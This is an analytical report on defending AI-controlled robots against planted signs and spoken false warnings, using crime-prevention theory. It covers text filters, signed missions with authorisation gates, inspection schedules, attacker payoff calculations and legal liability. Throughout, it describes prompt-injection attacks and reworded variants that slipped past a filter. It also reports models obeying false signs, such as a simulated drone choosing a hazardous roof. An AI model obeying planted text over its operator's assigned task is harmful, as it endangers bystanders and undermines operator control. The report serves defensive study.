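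The method asks twice so that the model can still read text when it is useful. If someone asks what a label says, the two replacement texts should lead to different answers, and the model then falls back on the genuine label. Across four models, the method corrected 67.9–75.0% of the errors that misleading text had caused, and made wrong 0.5–1.1% of the answers that had been correct despite the attack. The tests used misleading words and questions about images, and did not involve robots or orders.

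The method would protect some genuine signs better than others. Suppose a robot asks whether to continue along a corridor where a real sign warns that the floor ahead is unsafe. Both altered images would lack the warning, so unless the danger were otherwise visible, both answers would probably be to continue. The defence would then accept the matching answers and discard the warning. This is an inference from how the method works, since Lu and colleagues did not test it on a moving robot.

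In their preliminary experiment, two models answered 57.1% of questions correctly on images with misleading text. Changing how the text looked, for example by blurring it slightly or rotating it, raised accuracy to only 64.6%. Changing or removing the text's meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for images without an attack. A filter that leaves the words legible therefore offers little protection.

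A simpler filter checks the words. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested one on a simulated wheeled robot. The robot's software transcribes text from images and passes it to a language model, which chooses one of two zones. The filter's first stage looks for suspicious words and patterns, and blocks any message that names both zones. A second language model judges other messages that the first stage finds suspicious, and the filter blocks the message if that judgement fails.

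The filter reduced the average success rate of the attacks it was designed for from 83.5% across five models to zero. Dorzhiev then tried 19 reworded or disguised attacks, 30 times each, and 58 of the 570 trials (10.2%) succeeded. All 58 came from two versions, which worked almost every time. The first stage did not flag them, so the second model never examined them. The filter would therefore do almost nothing to stop an attacker who found either version, despite the low average success rate.

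The filter blocked none of 20 harmless commands, but each command named only one zone. The rule against naming two zones would also block an ordinary request to carry a box from one zone to the other. Much of the filter's success against disguised attacks came from this rule. In an earlier evaluation, a filter with simpler rules let through 52.6% of them.

A badly chosen filter can stop a system from detecting most genuine signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested defences against altered patterns on traffic signs, not written instructions. One defence partly reduced the attacks, but the system then detected only 4% of genuine signs. Another kept detection at 97% but seemed to offer the weakest protection. The paper recommends making sign recognition depend more on a sign's text. That may help against misleading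 patterns, but it could make a robot that acts on written orders more vulnerable to planted signs.

Selective filters make planting a misleading sign take more skill and rehearsal, because the text must pass the filter as harmless and still change what the model does. The extra effort may be small for someone who can test wording against a copy of the filter, but large otherwise.

### Checking who wrote the sign

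Authentication checks where an instruction came from, rather than filtering it by content. In its simplest form, the robot accepts instructions only from an approved list of people or devices and treats everything else as information about its surroundings. A warehouse worker might log in on a tablet to redirect a robot, while a paper sign with the same message would have no effect.

A signed code printed on a sign could let a robot check that the message came from the site operator. The operator would use a secret key to compute a digital signature from the message. The robot would hold the matching public key, which can verify a signature but not create one. If someone changed a single word, verification would fail. The code could contain both the message and the signature, and the robot's software would check them before the model received any instruction.

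A signature alone would not stop someone from copying a genuine code and sticking it up elsewhere. The signed message would also need to include the sign's location and an expiry date, and the robot would need to know its own position and the time. The operator would have to replace the code whenever the message changed. No robot study described here tested signs with signed codes, so their cost and reliability in practice are unknown.

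Signed codes also fail if the robot still obeys signs without a signature. Drivers in Leicester and Sunderland had no easy way to know that every QR code on a council parking machine was fake, but a developer can give a robot a firm rule to obey only signed codes at a particular site. The robot can apply that rule every time, as long as nobody there needs to direct it with an ordinary notice.

A model cannot verify the source of an instruction from a sign or transcript alone. With one prompt, Steinberg and Gal instructed models to act only on registered voices. The robots still stopped in 57.8% of trials with the most effective false warnings, because a transcript does not show who spoke. On Qwen3-VL, the rate rose from 84% to 94%. The researchers conclude that software should verify the speaker before the words reach the model.

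Even correct labels showing who is speaking may not be enough if the model decides how to use them. In one arrangement, the transcript labelled the operator as verified and the source of the false warning as unknown. These labels clearly lowered the false warnings' success rate on only one of the four models, InternVL, where it fell from 11.8% to 4.9%. When the operator's commands instead came through a separate text channel, the rates on all four models were between 2.2% and 3.9%. These figures include all the prompts and warnings, so they are lower than those for the most effective warnings. Keeping the operator's commands separate seems to help more than labelling every message and leaving the choice to the model.

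Burbano and colleagues object that authentication works only with a closed and well-defined group of trusted people. A household can tell a smart speaker whose voices to obey, but nobody can list in advance everyone a robot may have to respond to on a public street or in a disaster area.

A road worker beside a trench might hold up a handwritten board telling traffic to stop. The board has no signature and the worker may have no registered device, so a car that accepts only authenticated signs would ignore the board. If the car masked all text, its model would receive an image of a person holding a blank board and would have to infer the message from the rest of the scene. Burbano and colleagues point to videos of driverless cars struggling to understand workers directing traffic, so hiding text could worsen an existing problem.

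A road authority could give registered crews a device that broadcasts a digitally signed message. That would help at planned roadworks, but not when a pipe bursts and a neighbour stops the traffic before any crew arrives. The authority would also have to issue and cancel keys for many contractors, and a stolen device would let an attacker instruct robots as a worker could until the authority cancelled its key.

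Where authentication is practical, it hinders an attacker more than a filter does, because better wording or more rehearsal cannot produce a valid signature. The attacker needs access to a key, a registered device or a person who can use one. This would stop most strangers, but it might not stop employees and site owners who already have the right to put up instructions.

### Checking signs against maps and other sensors

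A robot that cannot verify who wrote a sign may still be able to check the sign's claim. It can consult its map if a sign reads "Road ends in 50 metres", or measure the drop with a range sensor if a sign labels a staircase as level ground. The robot compares the claim with this independent record or measurement, then decides whether to believe the sign, reject it or ask for help.

Stored maps like Waymo's would help most in exposing false signs about permanent features, such as the layout of a road. A temporary sign is harder to check because it reports something the map does not show. The road worker's board about the trench would fail a strict comparison with last month's map, even though the trench is real. A live record of planned roadworks would help, but it would still miss the burst pipe.

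A car could treat a roadworks sign as more credible if its other sensors also detected a trench, a parked lorry or cones than if the same words appeared on a wall beside a clear road. An attacker would then have to stage a more convincing scene, which requires more access to the site, or choose a claim that the sensors cannot test, which requires more knowledge of the robot. Staging a scene can be easy, however, as it was with the traffic cones in San Francisco and Denver.

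The spoken-warning experiment gives some support for checking claims against the camera's view. A false warning about a spill on the floor stopped the robot in 2.4% of trials, while one about a fault inside the motor stopped it in 10.9%. Steinberg and Gal attribute the difference to the camera, which can show the floor but not the inside of the motor. But a gas leak is also invisible, and that warning stopped the robot in only 3.8% of trials. The difference may therefore depend partly on the wording or on how models respond to particular dangers.

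Telling a model to check signs against the camera image is less dependable than building that check into separate software. A prompt that required warnings to agree with the image reduced the average stop rate from 67.6% to 30.6%, but on InternVL the rate rose from 45% to 71%. In the drone simulation by Burbano and colleagues, the model chose a hazardous roof when a sign recommended it, even though the debris on the roof was visible in the image.

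Adding sensors does not help if the software accepts each sensor's readings without comparing them with the others. In another part of his study, Dorzhiev fed false distance readings to a simulated robot's language model, which acted on them in all 90 attack trials. Unlike a planted sign, this attack required access to the robot's internal network. The result shows only that this controller did not check its sensor data for consistency, which is why Dorzhiev says the perfect success rate was to be expected.

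To decide whether to obey an order, a robot has to compare it with the task its operator assigned, because none of these checks can settle that question.

### Checking each action against the assigned task

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system built around this comparison. In its example, a hospital robot has to carry medicine to Station 101. On the way, it reads a notice that redirects all packages to Station 103. The new route is free of collisions and within the speed limit, so a safety check alone would allow it. The delivery is still wrong because nobody with authority changed the destination.

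Before the robot starts, software turns the operator's request into a structured mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, numerical limits such as speed, and an expiry time. The operator confirms the mission and signs it digitally. The language model can then propose any plan, but it cannot change the signed mission.

Each source of information has a label. Text from the camera can describe the surroundings, so the robot may report the notice about Station 101, but the text cannot change the destination, the object or any other protected part of the mission. If the station really has closed, an operator has to sign a new version of the mission.

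Every proposed action must pass two gates. The rule is

Exec(s, a, t) = G_A(s, a, t) ∧ G_S(s, a)

where a is the proposed action, s is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and t is the time. G_A is the authorisation gate, which accepts an action only if the signed mission permits it in that state and at that time. G_S is the safety gate, which checks for physical danger. The symbol ∧ means "and", so an action that fails either gate does not go to the motors.

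Chepuri and Srivastava also prove that the authorisation gate cannot accept an action outside the signed mission unless an attacker forges a signature or finds two different missions with the same digital fingerprint. Both are practically infeasible with standard cryptography. The proof assumes that the gate's software is correct and that the gate has accurate information about the robot's position and the proposed action. It holds even if the attacker completely controls the language model.

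The researchers wrote 11 actions that were unauthorised but physically safe. The safety gate alone accepted all 11. The two gates together rejected all of them and still accepted seven legitimate actions. Seven is too few to estimate how often the system would obstruct ordinary work, but the test shows that a safety check is not enough to block unauthorised actions.

They then attacked two language models in 240 trials, using false observations from sources such as camera text and speech transcripts. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The authorisation gate rejected all 109 proposed actions, so it gave the same protection to a model that usually resisted the attacks and one that usually complied.

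The number 109 overstates how varied the test was. The gate follows fixed rules, so it always gives the same answer for the same action and state. Neither model ever proposed an unauthorised action in one of the six attack categories, so the live trials tested the gate against five kinds of violation. The prototype also processed symbolic actions and was not connected to a simulator or a physical robot.

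Such a system can fail if the signed mission is incomplete. In one early case, the operator intended the robot to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission mistakenly left out that condition. The gate enforced the mission as written and could not detect the omission, so it accepted an unnecessary return to base. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

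Such details could be hard to specify for everyday work. A command to put a banana in the blue basket is easy to encode, but a command to sort fruit and vegetables requires the gate to rely on the robot's perception to identify each item. If a false label makes the robot identify a carrot as a fruit, the gate may receive an action that appears authorised. A similar problem arises if the robot registers its location as Room 101 when it is in Room 103.

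The robot also can no longer make sensible changes on its own. If the notice about Station 101 is genuine, the robot has to wait for someone to sign a new mission, perhaps while a patient waits for medicine. A site with staff on call may accept this delay more easily than a delivery company whose robots cross a city at night.

If the mission lets the car stop or choose another road within an approved area, the car can respond to the road worker's board without any change to the mission, but it could not follow the board to a new destination. This seems a better balance than ignoring all signs, because an unverified person can make the car more cautious but cannot give it a new task.

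To change the task, an attacker would need the operator's key or help from someone who has it, so the main added difficulty is getting access. An attacker without a key would need to know enough about the mission to find something harmful that it already allows. The easiest option is to make the robot stop, since almost every mission has to allow that. A prankster or protester who only wants the robot to wait may therefore need no more access or knowledge than before.

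## Inspection, limits on robot actions and fewer provocations

Besides target hardening, situational crime prevention includes measures that don't change the robot's model. They make it more likely that somebody notices a planted sign, limit what the sign can achieve, or address the grievances and excuses of the person who puts it up. No study appears to have evaluated these measures against planted signs, so the real-world figures below come from motels, buses, car parks and similar places.

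### Guardians and place managers

Felson's *Those Who Discourage Crime* describes three kinds of supervision. Guardians watch over targets, handlers (such as parents) watch over likely offenders, and managers watch over places. A remote operator who follows a delivery robot's camera feed is a guardian, and so is a passer-by who reports a strange notice. The wall the notice is on belongs to the place manager, and neither guardian has any authority over it.

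Linning, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Do Residents Matter Most in Reducing Crime?*, argue that place managers have the most power to prevent crime. Property rights allow them to arrange the space, set rules for its users, control who enters and acquire resources. In Chula Vista, California, five of the city's 27 motels accounted for more than half of all motel calls to the police. Police first advised the managers on prevention, and inspectors then checked whether they had acted. Finally, the city introduced operating permits, under which motels with too many calls had to agree on corrective action. Calls fell by 68% at the five worst motels and by 36% in the middle group. Places with extreme numbers often return towards normal anyway, so the programme may not have caused the whole fall.

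In a warehouse, one company often runs both the robots and the building, and any employee who finds a planted sign can take it down. On a street, the robot company may have no right to remove the sign, and the shopkeeper or council that does may have little reason to hurry. If a café owner put up the sign, the place manager is also the offender. A city that licenses delivery robots could settle some of this in advance by stating who removes signs from public property and how quickly. It could also approach owners of premises where people repeatedly report signs, as Chula Vista did with its motels.

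### Patrols, surfaces and reports from the public

A textbook chapter, *Situational measures and mechanisms*, describes a study of vandalism on buses in Manchester. On the upper deck, the rear seats of buses with only a driver had more than 20 times as much damage as the front seats of buses that also had a conductor. Differences between the passengers on each deck could not explain so large a gap. The chapter adds that a guardian's credibility may matter more than its capability, since even dummy cameras have deterred some offenders.

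A patrol passes a parking meter or warehouse aisle only briefly, so it is more likely to find a sign than to catch the person putting it up. Christchurch's council promised daily meter checks after the stickers in July 2026, and Auckland's parking officers looked for stickers on their normal rounds, according to News Wire. A robot operator could ask cleaners or security guards to look for unfamiliar notices on their usual rounds. They would need to know the robots' routes and roughly what the cameras can see, because an adult may easily overlook a sign at the height of a robot's camera.

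Tamper-evident surfaces make such checks faster. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by News Wire, tells drivers to be wary of QR codes that look recently attached or cover existing ones. A continuous printed pattern on a payment machine would make an added sticker more obvious, and a warehouse could confine all its notices to numbered frames so that anything outside a frame is suspect. This should work better against QR fraud than against planted signs, because a fake payment code has to be where drivers expect to pay. A planted sign can be anywhere a robot's camera points, and it isn't feasible to put tamper-evident surfaces along a whole street.

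The public can watch many more places than any patrol. Pedestrians can read a planted sign and may notice that it is odd, though they may not realise that a robot would act on it. Reducing anonymity is a standard situational technique, used for example in "How's my driving?" stickers on lorries. A phone number and an identification number on the side of a delivery robot would give pedestrians a similar way to report a sign.

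Reports achieve little if nobody with authority acts on them. In Kansas City, residents of one apartment building called the police an average of 55 times a month, and its owners refused to act. Officers found that a federal housing agency shared responsibility for the building. Calls fell by 60% only after the agency paid for guards and entry checks. Linning and colleagues conclude that residents can identify problems and supply information but can rarely carry out the solution. A reporting line for robots would therefore need a log of when and where each sign appeared, and a named person at each site who can remove it.

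### Remote operators and reports from robots

Evidence on closed-circuit television (CCTV) is a rough guide to what cameras on robots might add. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), a review of 40 years of research, found a significant but modest reduction in crime, especially in car parks and residential areas. In a 2020 review of 76 studies, summarised by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, schemes operated by security personnel reduced crime the most. If this carries over to robots, a camera that somebody monitors should deter more crime than one that only records. But a robot's camera covers a place only while the robot is passing, unlike a fixed camera, which covers it all day.

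A remote operator cannot watch every robot continuously. Since the models in the sorting experiment nearly always mentioned the note when they followed it, software could save an image and alert the operator whenever a plan cites writing in the scene as a reason for changing the task. This would not stop the first robot from following the sign, but it might protect the next one. It would work only with models that write out their reasoning, and nobody appears to have tested it on robots in service.

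Most alerts would be false. Suppose a fleet captures 10,000 pieces of text a day, one of them planted, and the software flags 90% of planted signs and 1% of ordinary ones. The operator would receive about 100 false alerts a day and, on most days, one real alert. People who check so many harmless signs are likely to start dismissing alerts without looking.

Remembering approved signs would reduce false alerts, since robots pass the same shop names and door notices every day. If staff had already approved 95% of the ordinary signs on their routes, about five false alerts a day would remain. The software would have to detect when the words on a known sign changed, and a new route would have many unfamiliar signs at first.

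### Time to removal

Removing a sign sooner reduces N, the number of robots exposed to it in the earlier payoff formula. If a robots pass each hour and the sign stays up for T hours, then

N = a × T

The table assumes five robots an hour and the same £15 in costs as before. The last column gives the chance that a sign with a 4% success rate works at least once, if encounters are independent.

| Time until removal | Robots exposed (N) | Payoff at 27% success, £2 each | Payoff at 4% success, £50 each | Chance of at least one success at 4% |
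|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 | −£12.30 | −£5 | 18% |
| 4 hours | 20 | −£4.20 | £25 | 56% |
| 8 hours | 40 | £6.60 | £65 | 80% |
| 24 hours | 120 | £49.80 | £225 | 99% |

The low-value attack breaks even after about five and a half hours and the high-value attack after an hour and a half. Two inspections in an eight-hour shift could make the low-value attack unprofitable without changing the robot's model, but the high-value attack would still be profitable. Removing signs is less useful against a prankster who needs only one success, because a sign left up for four hours still has a better than even chance of working.

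Predictable inspections help the offender. With one check at the same time every day, a sign put up at a random moment lasts 12 hours on average, but an offender who knows the schedule can make it last almost 24 by putting it up just after the inspector leaves. Irregular checks cost no more and reduce this advantage.

Reports from robots can shorten the exposure further. If each robot has an independent probability d of reporting the sign, and staff need R hours to respond, the expected number exposed is roughly

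N ≈ 1/d + a × R

With d at 20% and a two-hour response, N is 5 + 10 = 15. The high-value attack would still make £15, mostly because of robots that passed after the first report. If the whole fleet ignored the sign immediately after the first report, N would fall to about 5 and the attack would lose £5. Warning other robots quickly may therefore help more than improving the detector. The formula underestimates N if the robots are identical, since all of them may fail to report the same sign.

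### Signs that leave no trace and the cost of recording everyone

Inspection will miss signs that are gone before anyone looks, such as a sheet of paper held up as a robot passes, a message shown briefly on a screen, or a sign that the offender later removes. The robot's own record may then be the only evidence. A sign that lasts a few seconds is also much less attractive to an offender than one left in place, because it reaches few robots and somebody usually has to be present or control the screen.

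A misdirected parcel may go unnoticed for days, and the operator may have deleted the images by then. Keeping the image with the plan it influenced would let an investigator see whether a sign was responsible. To identify someone who put up the sign earlier, however, the operator would need images from before anything suspicious had happened, and almost everyone in them would be an innocent passer-by.

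*Ethics and Situational Crime Prevention*, a 2025 book that covers surveillance of public and private spaces, argues that evidence that a measure works is not enough to justify it, because the measure can still harm more people than it benefits or violate a right such as free movement. The College of Policing (2015) rates the evidence that CCTV reduces crime as very strong, but has no information on the economic costs. For robots, even the benefit is unknown, so it is hard to justify storing faces from every journey in case a robot meets a planted sign.

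A log of suspect text can be intrusive. It could include placards at a demonstration, a letter in someone's hand or a union notice in a warehouse, and an employer might use it to monitor staff. An operator could keep only the part of the image that contains the writing, blur people and delete unconfirmed alerts within days. These limits would protect bystanders but would also make it harder to trace an offender. An image of the text and a record of its location are enough for removing signs and warning other robots.

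### Liability in the United States

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) applies it to an imaginary company founder who defaces stop signs near a competitor's driverless car plant. A car misses one of the signs and someone is injured. One provision covers a person who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. A prosecutor could argue that the sign transmits information to the car. Courts have read the law broadly when public safety was at stake, and one applied it to a man who jammed a police radio system.

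The defence could reply that the founder never got past any security. In another case, a gambler found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it pay out, and the court refused to treat this as hacking. Calo and colleagues consider an altered sign that a classifier misreads. They think it "feels like a stretch" to call such a small change in the visible world a transmission, and conclude that the law is unclear. Words addressed to a robot are easier to describe as a command, so a planted sign may fit the provision slightly better.

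The Supreme Court narrowed a different part of the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Unauthorised access now depends on whether a person enters part of a computer that is closed to them, which the court described as a gate being up or down. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, argues that someone who plants text for an AI agent does not pass through a gate, because the text is in their own content and the agent is entitled to read it. The argument seems to fit a notice on a shopkeeper's own wall especially well.

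Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, takes the opposite view of some prompt injection. He compares it to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a website expects ordinary data, and argues that bypassing a restriction in the code is unauthorised access. His examples are users who make a chatbot produce forbidden material, and they don't include people who leave text for someone else's machine. He also acknowledges the difference between a "real barrier" and a "speed bump". A robot that accepts any instruction it sees has neither, but if it had an authorisation gate and someone bypassed it, the case for unauthorised access would be stronger. A technical defence might therefore also help a prosecutor.

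Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that the court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* held, on the facts before it, that the user of an AI tool, not the tool itself, "accesses" a website. The case did not concern a stranger who redirects someone else's tool.

Small attacks may also fall below the law's thresholds. According to Calo and colleagues, liability generally requires at least $5,000 in total damage, an injury, a threat to public safety or health, harm to medical equipment, or attacks on many computers. By the lower published estimate, the egg attacks in Denver cost Waymo less than $5,000 in total. The law also punishes attempts, which raises the question of whether one sign is an attempt against every machine that passes it. It has no exception for security research, so a researcher who tested signs on robots in public could face the same uncertainty as an offender.

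State traffic laws can apply whether or not a planted sign counts as hacking. New York makes it an offence to interfere with official traffic-control devices (Public.Law, *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1115*), and states commonly prohibit private signs that imitate official ones. These laws suit a false instruction stuck over a stop sign but not a note on a warehouse shelf. Identity theft, the main charge in the Manhattan parking case, fits a scheme that collects drivers' details but has no obvious application to a sign that sends a robot the wrong way.

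Courts have other powers over people already before them. Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking* describes how a Brazilian labour court imposed sanctions in May 2026 over prompt injection in a lawsuit. A robot operator would first have to find the person who put up the sign.

The law could instead place more responsibility on operators. Khanna proposes a duty for companies that deploy AI agents to take reasonable precautions against planted text. Khanna would also extend the CFAA to people who make an authorised system act outside its user's aims. A duty of care would give operators a reason to inspect and keep records even when no offender is found.

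### Liability in Britain

For public roads in England and Wales, the closest offence is *Causing danger to road-users*, under section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988. It applies to anyone who intentionally, and without lawful authority or reasonable cause, puts something on or over a road, interferes with a vehicle, or interferes directly or indirectly with traffic equipment. It must be obvious to a reasonable person that the act would create a danger of injury to a person or serious damage to property.

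In *Director of Public Prosecutions v D*, published by The National Archives, the High Court considered a sign that somebody had put on the carriageway. A car had ended up against a tree, and its tyre marks suggested that the driver had swerved suddenly. The court said the prosecution did not need to prove that the sign had contributed to the crash. A person who planted a dangerous sign for driverless cars could therefore be guilty even if every car ignored it, and prosecutors would not have to explain why a model behaved as it did.

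According to LCCSA's *Director of Public Prosecutions v D* (2006), a note from an association of London criminal solicitors, the test of danger is what a reasonable bystander would think, whether or not the bystander drives. A bystander might see no danger in a paper sign that only a machine would obey. But the Act also takes account of circumstances the accused knew about, so evidence that they had tested the sign on a driving model could matter a great deal.

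Section 22A does not apply in Scotland, but a consultation paper from the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart discussed extending it there. Their joint recommendations on automated vehicles included an aggravated offence of causing danger to road users in England and Wales (Scottish Law Commission, 2022). These road offences do not address a robot that puts stock in the wrong container.

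Whether other English offences apply depends on details of the sign. An offence under the Criminal Damage Act 1971 requires destroying or damaging someone else's property. Writing on a machine's screen in permanent marker would probably qualify, but attaching a sheet of paper that comes off cleanly might not. The Fraud Act 2006 requires a dishonest false representation and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss. It expressly covers representations to a device that responds without human involvement. But an order is neither true nor false, so a prosecutor would have to rely on a false claim within it, such as a claim to speak for the operator. A prankster also may not intend any gain or loss of money or property.

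The Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits unauthorised acts in relation to a computer if the person intends to impair its operation. Whether putting paper in front of a camera is such an act seems as uncertain as the question about transmission in American law.

In the payoff formula, a heavier penalty increases L, the offender's loss if caught. This deters only people who think they might be caught. For someone who believes that nobody will trace the sign, q is zero, so q·L is zero however heavy the penalty. Clearer laws would probably deter employees and rival companies most, because they have jobs or licences to lose and are easier to identify.

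### Limits on what a misled robot can do

Reducing rewards means accepting that some planted signs will mislead robots and limiting what the attacker gains when they do. The textbook's examples include removable car radios and prepaid cards. A fraudster can't get money from a delivery robot that has no authority to spend it, and a thief has little reason to divert a robot whose locked compartment opens only at the delivery address with the customer's code.

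If a spending cap lowered an offender's gain per success from £50 to £2, the offender would need a sign 25 times as reliable to break even. The cap would have to limit each robot's daily total as well as each payment, or an offender could collect £2 from the same robot many times.

These limits do not depend on recognising the attack. They are simpler than a signed mission, because the software only has to compare an amount, a position or a speed with a fixed maximum. But they permit any wrong action below the maximum, so a robot confined to one warehouse can still put every item in the wrong container.

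Speed and force limits mainly protect bystanders. The energy in a collision depends on the robot's mass m and speed v:

E = ½mv²

Slowing a 50 kg robot from 2 metres per second to 1 reduces its kinetic energy from 100 joules to 25. Someone who planted a sign to make the robot hit a person would then cause a less serious injury, but a thief would hardly care and might even prefer a slower robot.

Operators can require a person to confirm costly or irreversible acts. If 200 robots each made 20 deliveries a day and 1% of deliveries needed approval, one employee could handle the 40 daily requests. At 20%, there would be 800, and staff would probably start to approve them without checking. The person also needs to see the original order and the camera image, because a summary written by the robot's model could repeat the sign's false explanation and make the unauthorised act sound reasonable.

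Other offenders want attention, and a robot that blocks a pavement for 20 minutes makes a better video than one that moves aside and resumes its journey after a few seconds. Quick recovery would reduce that reward, much as removing graffiti promptly denies its author an audience. It would not satisfy protesters who want robots gone, or stop those willing to stand in a robot's way.

### Wortley's critique and the reply

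Early situational prevention assumed that the offender arrived with a motive and looked for an opportunity. In a series of papers from 1996, the psychologist Richard Wortley argued that the setting can also supply the motive. *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (Cornish and Clarke, 2003) summarises his four kinds of precipitator, or situational trigger. Prompts put the idea of an offence in someone's mind. Pressures come from friends, crowds or people in authority. Permissions weaken moral restraint, for example by making the victim seem unworthy of concern. Provocations, such as frustration, crowding or loss of privacy, arouse anger.

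Wortley proposed that precipitators first make a person ready to offend, and that the person then weighs the costs and benefits. If he is right, a programme that deals only with the second stage leaves the precipitators in place. It may also add new ones, because conspicuous locks, barriers and bossy notices can provoke people.

Cornish and Clarke accepted much of Wortley's argument but thought its practical use was limited. Their reply describes three idealised types of offender. The predatory offender arrives ready to offend and responds only to effort, risk and reward. The mundane offender is mostly law-abiding but commits minor offences when they seem excusable, and the provoked offender reacts to circumstances. They argue that a single irritation rarely gives a motive to someone who had none. Provocations matter most when they threaten life, occur in places people cannot leave, affect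 something central to a person's life, happen repeatedly, or push someone who is already motivated into offending. Wortley had worked on prisons, where several of these conditions occur together.

They also feared that attention to motives would draw the field back towards vague programmes for changing offenders, but they still added provocation to their scheme, expanding it from 16 techniques to 25. The reply is persuasive about burglars, but it rests more on argument than on measurement. They admit that researchers had rarely looked for the effects of precipitators, so the limited evidence did not show that precipitators were unimportant.

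### Protests, pranks and public rules

Encounters with robots meet some of Cornish and Clarke's conditions. A tourist who steps around one delivery robot has little cause for anger, but a resident who uses a wheelchair may meet several every day on a narrow pavement and have no other route. Robotaxis may threaten a taxi driver's livelihood. In such cases, reducing provocation could prevent offences that no filter would address. An operator could answer complaints promptly, keep robots off narrow pavements, limit their number at busy times and make them give way. These proposals are inferences from the theory, and the published cases do not show whether they reduce attacks on robots.

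Pranksters and irritated shopkeepers resemble the mundane offender. They can easily think that delaying a robot for a minute hurts nobody, just as some shoplifters tell themselves that the store is insured. In the way that litter bins give people an easy alternative to littering, a simple request process would let a café owner ask operators to keep robots away from the door and get a reply within a day or two. An owner who could get that result lawfully would have less reason and less excuse to put up a misleading sign.

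Committed protesters do not fit any of the three types well. Someone who regards blocking robots as a public duty needs no excuse, and reminding them that it is wrong will either have no effect or backfire. Cornish and Clarke warn that petty or unenforceable rules can provoke even mundane offenders, and that a notice against an offence can bring it to mind. A label on a robot forbidding people to show it signs might suggest the idea to many who had never thought of it. Letting protesters object through a consultation or a licensing hearing would at least avoid adding a grievance, though some would continue anyway.

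A public statement that a machine never takes orders from posted text would be less provocative, because it describes the machine without accusing anyone. Auckland's similar rule about QR codes was advice to potential victims. From the statement about robots, would-be offenders would learn not to expect a result, and place managers would learn that any notice giving orders to a robot is unauthorised. It could also correct the impression of people who had read only the highest laboratory success rates.

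Publicity can affect offenders even when their real risk does not change. *Situational measures and mechanisms* describes a property-marking scheme in three South Wales villages that police and the press promoted heavily. Burglary fell, and Gloria Laycock, who studied the scheme, concluded that the publicity had convinced local offenders that the marking worked. A false statement about robots would probably fail sooner, because anyone could test it with a few paper signs.

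The wording also has to allow for genuine warnings. A driverless car that ignored all posted text would ignore a handwritten warning beside a trench. A more accurate statement would be that signs can make the machine slow down, stop or choose another permitted route, but can never make it change destination, open its compartment or authorise a payment. This is harder to remember than "never", and pranksters could learn from it that a sign can still stop the robot. Operators of warehouse robots, which seldom need to obey handwritten notices, could use the simpler rule.

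## Which defences stop attacks and which move them

Making a robot ignore planted signs prevents a crime if the attacker gives up. It only displaces the crime if the attacker turns to a robot that still obeys signs, or uses a traffic cone instead. Nobody has counted how often either happens with planted signs, but criminologists have studied displacement in other crimes for about fifty years, and their results give some idea of what to expect.

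### Six ways for a crime to move

An offender whose usual crime becomes harder can change the place, time, target, method or type of crime. In a sixth form of displacement, somebody else replaces the offender. The examples below are hypothetical.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | A prankster moves from a street where staff check for signs to one where they do not |
| Time | The same prankster puts the sign up just after the evening check |
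| Target | A thief turns from one company's delivery robots to another's |
| Method | A protester shouts a false warning instead of displaying a sign |
| Type of crime | A thief who cannot divert a robot steals parcels from doorsteps |
| Offender | An organiser recruits someone new after police arrest the person who put up the signs |

Displacement can be malign, which is criminologists' term for when the new crime is worse than the one it replaced. Clarke gives the example of New York subway token booths, which some offenders attacked with petrol fires after the transit authority made them bullet-proof. Displacement can also be benign, as when a protester stops using signs and stands in front of robots instead. The protester can then delay only one robot at a time, and everyone can see who is responsible.

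### The evidence on whether crime always moves

The belief that crime always moves follows from the view that people commit crimes because of their character or upbringing, so a lock changes only where and when they do it. In the rational choice perspective, displacement depends on whether the offender has an alternative that serves the same purpose without too much effort or risk. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43% said they would look for another opportunity after something prevented a burglary.

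West Germany provided a large accidental test when it began to enforce a motorcycle helmet law. A person who stole a motorcycle on impulse rarely had a helmet, and riding without one now attracted the police. Between 1980 and 1986, motorcycle thefts fell by more than 100,000, while car thefts rose by only a few thousand and bicycle thefts ended the period lower than they began. If the thieves had wanted transport or excitement from any vehicle, car and bicycle thefts should have risen by about as much as motorcycle thefts fell. Clarke suggests that a bicycle was too poor a substitute and that a car was harder to steal and drive.

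The broadest evidence comes from *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), which reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures containing 574 observations of whether crime had moved. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations, and the opposite, diffusion of benefits, appeared in 27%. Diffusion of benefits means that crime also falls beyond the places or targets a measure protects. When displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

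The 26% figure is the share of observations in which the data looked consistent with some movement, not the share of prevented crimes that reappeared elsewhere. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident conclusion, and a few reported displacement or diffusion without giving data. The percentages are still hard to reconcile with the view that crime always moves. An earlier review by Hesseling, which Clarke cites, found no displacement in 22 of 55 studies and did not find that all the crime had moved in any of them.

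Diffusion of benefits can happen in two ways. Offenders may overestimate how far the protection extends. When a British bus company put cameras on five of its 80 double-deckers, damage fell across the whole fleet, apparently because schoolchildren believed that most of the buses had cameras. Offenders may also conclude that a type of crime is no longer worth the effort. On the Kirkholt housing estate in northern England, coin-operated gas and electricity meters were removed from many homes, so burglars could no longer count on finding cash. This and other measures helped reduce burglaries from 526 to 132 a year, and burglaries also fell in homes that had received no extra security.

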